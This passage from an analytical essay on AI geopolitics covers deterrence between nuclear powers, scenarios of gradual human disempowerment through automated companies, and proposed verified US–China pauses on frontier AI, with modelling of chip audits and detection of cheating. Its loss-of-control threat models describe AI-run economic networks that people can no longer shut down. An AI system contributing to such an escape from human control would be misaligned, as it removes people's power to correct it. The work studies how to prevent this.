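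James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a large lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. To disarm its rival, the leading country would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment, and it could never test the plan. The defender could add decoys, randomize its tactics, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

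If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower has much less to fear from falling behind, and much less reason to attack. His argument is persuasive about invasion but weaker about slower forms of domination, such as economic dependence. He does think a nuclear state could also resist coercion over its most important interests. His argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could attack because it feared a perfect first strike that was in fact impossible. Mueller also argues that China might not attack at all, because it may be content to let the Americans get to AGI first, copy them, and then put the technology to better use. Destroying American data centres would spoil that plan. Chinese developers already rely on American models enough to make this plausible, but the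 plan would be less attractive if the Americans stopped releasing their best models.

How fast the gap between rivals is about to change probably matters more than how large it is now. Two states that stay level gain little by attacking each other, and a state that is far behind has little chance of winning. The worst situation seems to be when two states are nearly level and both think one of them is about to pull ahead permanently.

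A slowdown could create that situation. If the leader halted until its rival caught up, and both then raced through a transition lasting a few months, each could fear that a lead of weeks would be decisive. If both instead moved slowly during the transition, a small lead would matter less, and the side behind would have more time to respond. Letting the follower catch up would also make a monopoly less likely, and Burdette and Demelash see a greater risk of war in a monopoly.

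### Losing control without a war

Rivals that never attack each other could still harm everyone else. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this might happen even if no single AI system tries to seize power. In his scenario, companies first use AI to advise managers, then let it make most decisions because it is faster and more profitable. Automated companies in construction, materials, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can make everything they need without human help.

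People eventually notice that this network of companies isn't serving their interests. By then it meets too many of their basic needs, and protects itself too well, for them to shut it down. The companies keep expanding and in the end use up or destroy resources that people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls this kind of development a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the result doesn't depend on who carries out each step. If one company insists that people approve every important decision, a faster competitor takes its customers. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 20 percent a year while the automated one grows by 50 percent. After ten years the automated company is about nine times as large. Most of the economy would then run without human approval, even though nobody had decided that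 it should.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to governments and culture. People have some power over institutions through their votes and consumer choices, but also because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a government can collect its taxes from AI companies and rely on AI for its defence. It then has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

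The changes can reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of the money can influence laws, and people who no longer earn much have less power to object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence without any sudden jump in AI capability. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of a gradual erosion of control, so sabotage between states is only part of their answer to AI's dangers.

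The main objection is that obedient AI should help its owners avoid this. Paul Christiano replied to Critch that if people had AI systems that truly served them, those systems would warn them when a business decision threatened their long-term interests. People would still own shares in the automated companies and could vote for governments that taxed and regulated those companies. Past automation removed many jobs without taking power away from people in general.

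Each of these points has a weakness. A warning helps a company's owners only if the company can act on it without falling too far behind competitors that don't. Shares protect only the people who own them, and only while the law enforces their rights. Earlier machines still needed human workers, which gave those workers bargaining power that they might lose this time. The objection is strongest if AI makes it easier for competitors to reach and enforce agreements. It is unclear whether AI will do this faster than it increases the pressure to automate, and neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues can say how likely their outcome is.

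Rivalry between near-equals probably makes this danger worse. A company or army with a long lead can keep people in charge of important decisions even if that slows it down, but one with an equal rival would lose ground with every delay. A single holder of advanced AI wouldn't face that outside pressure, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill, which is another way for people to lose influence.

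A slowdown at the frontier might do little to help. If a cap on research led companies to serve more customers instead, AI could spread through the economy faster. The models would be weaker than without the cap, and governments would have more time to pass laws. But a rule that covers only research wouldn't stop a bank or an army from handing its decisions to the AI it already has.

### Whom the checks protect

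Checks between rivals don't all protect the public:

| Check | What it does for the rivals | What it does for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Discourages a bid for dominance | Helps if it prevents a loss of control, but can start a war |
| Nuclear retaliation | Discourages invasion | Prevents some wars by putting civilians at risk |
| Spying | Warns governments of a rival's progress | Little, as long as the findings stay secret |
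| Inspection with published results | Shows whether the other side is cheating | Lets courts, voters and journalists act on the findings |
| Competition for customers | Little, since each company may lose | Gives more people access to good AI, but encourages automation |

The threat of sabotage protects a government from foreign AI but doesn't protect citizens from their own government. The United States and China could deter each other while each used obedient AI to control its own population. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would damage liberal democracy as well as increase the risks of war and loss of control. Fear of sabotage also gives a government an excuse to keep its AI projects secret, which makes them harder for a legislature or the press to monitor.

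Rivals could also cooperate at other people's expense. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and exclude the rest. The public would benefit if this made states less afraid of each other, but members could also use the standards to keep new competitors out.

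The rivals' interests are closest to the public's where a danger would affect everyone. Fearon expects the United States and China to share an interest in keeping AI that could design deadly germs away from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors would find limits on this kind of AI much harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, because the same biology is also used to make medicines and vaccines.

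## A verified pause by the United States and China

Chips are easier to inspect than biology because the best ones come from a handful of factories and AI companies keep most of them in enormous data centres. Two detailed plans for an international pause rely on this by having the United States and China count each other's chips.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, describes Plan A as a year-by-year scenario. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

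Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because it shares the United States' fears about AI. He adds that an "enforced tie" would suit China because it is losing the race.

The two governments would take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring these data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

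From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would train new models in the audited data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would stop raising the ceiling. Developers would keep the resulting AI in guarded data centres, have AI from other companies watch it, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. The pause could continue past 2040 if they hadn't succeeded by then.

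Alexander gives several reasons not to plan for a much longer delay. One is that agreements collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026. Another is that training gets cheaper, and inspectors couldn't find every site if a university's computers were enough to train dangerous AI.

Another reason is the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors might miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Parrack's figures give a similar answer. They imply that research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, so the secret project would work about 12 percent as fast as one with all the country's chips. It would need about eight years to make the progress the larger project would make in one. Better methods would shorten this. *Additional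 research for Plan A* acknowledges that estimates about covert projects remain very uncertain.

To discourage open cheating, each country could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own. This resembles the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, except that the two sides would set it up deliberately. An essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A covers monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but has no real procedures for making decisions. The two governments would need such procedures as soon as one wanted to raise the ceiling and the other didn't.

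### A draft agreement that stops earlier

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose stopping before AI can automate AI research and continuing the halt for decades if necessary. Lifland calls this Plan S and would be willing to negotiate either plan.

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper threshold. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about half their peak speed, they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

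AI can keep becoming more capable even if governments limit the number of operations in a training run. If methods improve sixfold a year, a training run at the upper limit in two years would be as good as one 36 times as large today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

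Plan A would do the opposite and make all AI research public, so that outsiders could judge whether it is safe. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one reader objected that researchers might then publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that keeping such a method from the public wouldn't help much if both governments still knew it, since each could use it in secret. Plan A is meant to slow the search for better methods, but it wouldn't stop researchers from sharing what they find.

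| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, then a pause | No new training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Public | Banned if it advances general AI |
| Who decides | The United States and China | A council that starts with the United States and China and can expand |
| Other countries | Accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth | Get similar benefits for joining, or face export controls and sanctions |
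| Enforcement | Each side can destroy the other's computing power | Sanctions, then other means of disrupting a dangerous project |
| Restart | Around 2040, or later if AI isn't safe enough | When experts agree on how to make superintelligence safe and other conditions are met |

### How many contenders each plan would leave

Plan A would deliberately keep the United States and China level, and it would also let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that if all research were public, a newcomer with enough money could buy computing power and go straight to training a frontier model.

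These companies would be much less independent than today's developers, because two governments would control their chips and decide how capable their models could be. Other countries would get access to the best AI but hardly any say over it. If the enforcement worked, the arrangement would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton, even with two governments in charge and dozens of companies building AI. Around 2040, the governments would also give AI systems they trusted the final say over the use of nuclear weapons, while people continued to run ordinary policy.

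The draft agreement would probably add fewer contenders. Its limit on training is well below the computing power used for today's best models, and those models could stay in use. A follower without such a model couldn't legally use that much computing power to train one, and the ban on research would make it harder to match one with less. A pause usually helps followers because they can rise to the leader's level, but this one would restrict them too. They could still catch up by stealing a model or breaking the agreement.

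Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, but don't specify who would run it. If only that project were allowed to go further, there would be only one contender, and power would be as concentrated as under a national project, but on a world scale.

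Third countries matter more the longer a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. By then, matching today's frontier would be far cheaper. Without a way to bring in or restrain other countries, a pause by the United States and China could end with several more countries at the frontier.

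### How the agreement would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Raising the limit in small steps would keep developers closer together, because those behind could catch up at each new limit.

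Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing safely. Judging whether those conditions had been met would be hard. Experts might agree that AI was safe enough while a government still feared unemployment, or the reverse. Companies would also have a strong financial interest in passing whatever test the organisation chose.

Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke suggests four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. Disputes over withdrawal can last much longer. The United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

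### Why time runs out

Gan asks how long two countries would voluntarily keep such an agreement. In the model, both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research, and the follower stays six months behind. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes development.

The leader then has until the follower catches up to discover the cheating and respond. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, the same as when the leader halts alone. But growing computing power doubles the speed of research every year, so a follower that waits before cheating can cover the same distance faster. It needs 8.6 months after a year of pausing, and 5.7 months after two years.

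The rest of the argument depends on what each country would gain from cheating. Gan assigns these values to each outcome:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because getting caught leads to a race. If *p* is its chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average. Once *p* reaches about 32 percent, this is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating, so inspectors can make cheating unattractive without catching most cheats.

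Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a continuing violation, and *w* the number of months available. The chance of catching a cheat in time is

p = 1 − e^(−mw).

To reach 32 percent, inspectors need a monthly detection rate *m* of at least 0.383/*w*, where *w* is the number of months available. That is about 0.032 a month if they have 12 months, and twice that if they have six.

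Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, in the same units as the table, where *m* is the monthly detection rate. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a detection rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

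If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. The model doesn't apply after that because the 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, it has less time to respond and cooperation ends at month 10.9. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the agreement also commits the follower to matching the leader's safety research, since that makes the pause more valuable to both.

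### What the time limit assumes

Deterring a country from cheating takes less monitoring than stopping one that cheats anyway. At the 32 percent detection rate, a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than the two countries would pay for.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan's example assumes that governments see a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both race. If they believed the 80 percent in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat would become believable after about six months, and cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Great fear of AI can therefore make this kind of agreement harder to start.

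It is also unclear how much the follower would gain by cheating. If it cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, the follower would pass the frozen frontier, but the leader would still finish the transition first after restarting. The time limit therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable even to a country that doesn't finish first, for example because it could use its better AI against its rival before either finished.

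Chip inspections could also change the result. In the model, a country that cheats can use its growing computing power, but under Plan A new chips would go to audited data centres. A secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed, and that stock would grow little if inspectors controlled the factories. So chip controls would do more to sustain the agreement than faster detection alone. They would help much less if a government openly seized its audited data centres, since it could then use everything it had built during the pause.

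Slower growth in computing power would also help. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9, and if it doesn't grow, the follower's catch-up time doesn't shrink. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion prefers a variant called Plan A*, which would heavily restrict the supply of chips but allow methods to improve. The participant thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A would instead add many new data centres, which would bring more economic benefits but leave more computing power for someone to seize.

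### Closer rivals have less time

A stronger follower, which depends less on copying, leaves the leader less time to respond. Gan varies the follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's at the same level of capability, while keeping it six months behind:

| Follower's own research speed | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|
| 13% of the leader's (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
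| 27% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 71%, with no copying | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100%, with no copying | 4.4 months | Never |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with this follower could begin, but by my calculation from Gan's formula, it would last about five months.

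China is probably stronger than the follower in the main example. If China does research at about a third of American speed, as Parrack's figures imply, an agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. These durations depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, so they are much less reliable than the direction of the effect.

If two countries are equally capable, one that cheats moves ahead immediately, so whether and how long cooperation holds depends on how large a lead it needs to dominate the other. If it needs 12 months of progress at the original full speed, cooperation holds until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, cooperation never starts. Under the same formula, a five-year pause like Plan A's would need tight control of chips, because by the end of the pause a country that could use all its computing power would make those 12 months of progress in about 16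 days.

A delay that lets rivals catch up can therefore weaken the agreement that made the delay possible. The same problem can arise before an agreement begins, if the United States pauses early, as Lifland wants, and China continues at full speed. Each month of the pause would then shorten the time China needs to catch up by a month. In the main example, that time starts at 12 months and would fall below the 6.9 months an agreement requires after about five months. Pausing alone might persuade China to negotiate, but waiting too long for an answer would make the resulting agreement harder to keep.

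Plan A gives up the protection of a lead and relies on audits, public research and the threat to destroy computing power. A large American lead would give the United States more time to respond to cheating but would also give China less reason to sign. In Gan's model, when the leader's expected share of control after a race rises from 50 to 55 percent, cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9, because the follower has less to gain from a pause that preserves its weaker position.

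### How much danger a pause would remove

Gan finds that a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent if both countries comply and the danger ends when one of them completes the transition. A 12-month halt by the leader alone lowers it almost as much, to 29 percent. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without letting the follower overtake. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month one lowers it to 2.3 percent.

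The pause helps much less if both countries still have to complete the transition. The risk after a 24-month pause is then 79 percent instead of 7 percent, because the follower's own transition is still dangerous after the leader has finished. The result also depends on how fast AI advances. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk after a 24-month pause is 26 percent, even if the danger ends when the first country finishes.

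Plan A is meant to have both countries advance together, so the 79 percent figure fits it better than the 7 percent one. But the 79 percent figure also depends on the follower's slower safety research. Under Plan A, the follower could use all the leader's safety research, and the restart would wait until researchers were confident that superintelligence would be safe. The risk would be far lower if they were right, but if they were wrong, both countries might rely on the same mistaken method at the same time.
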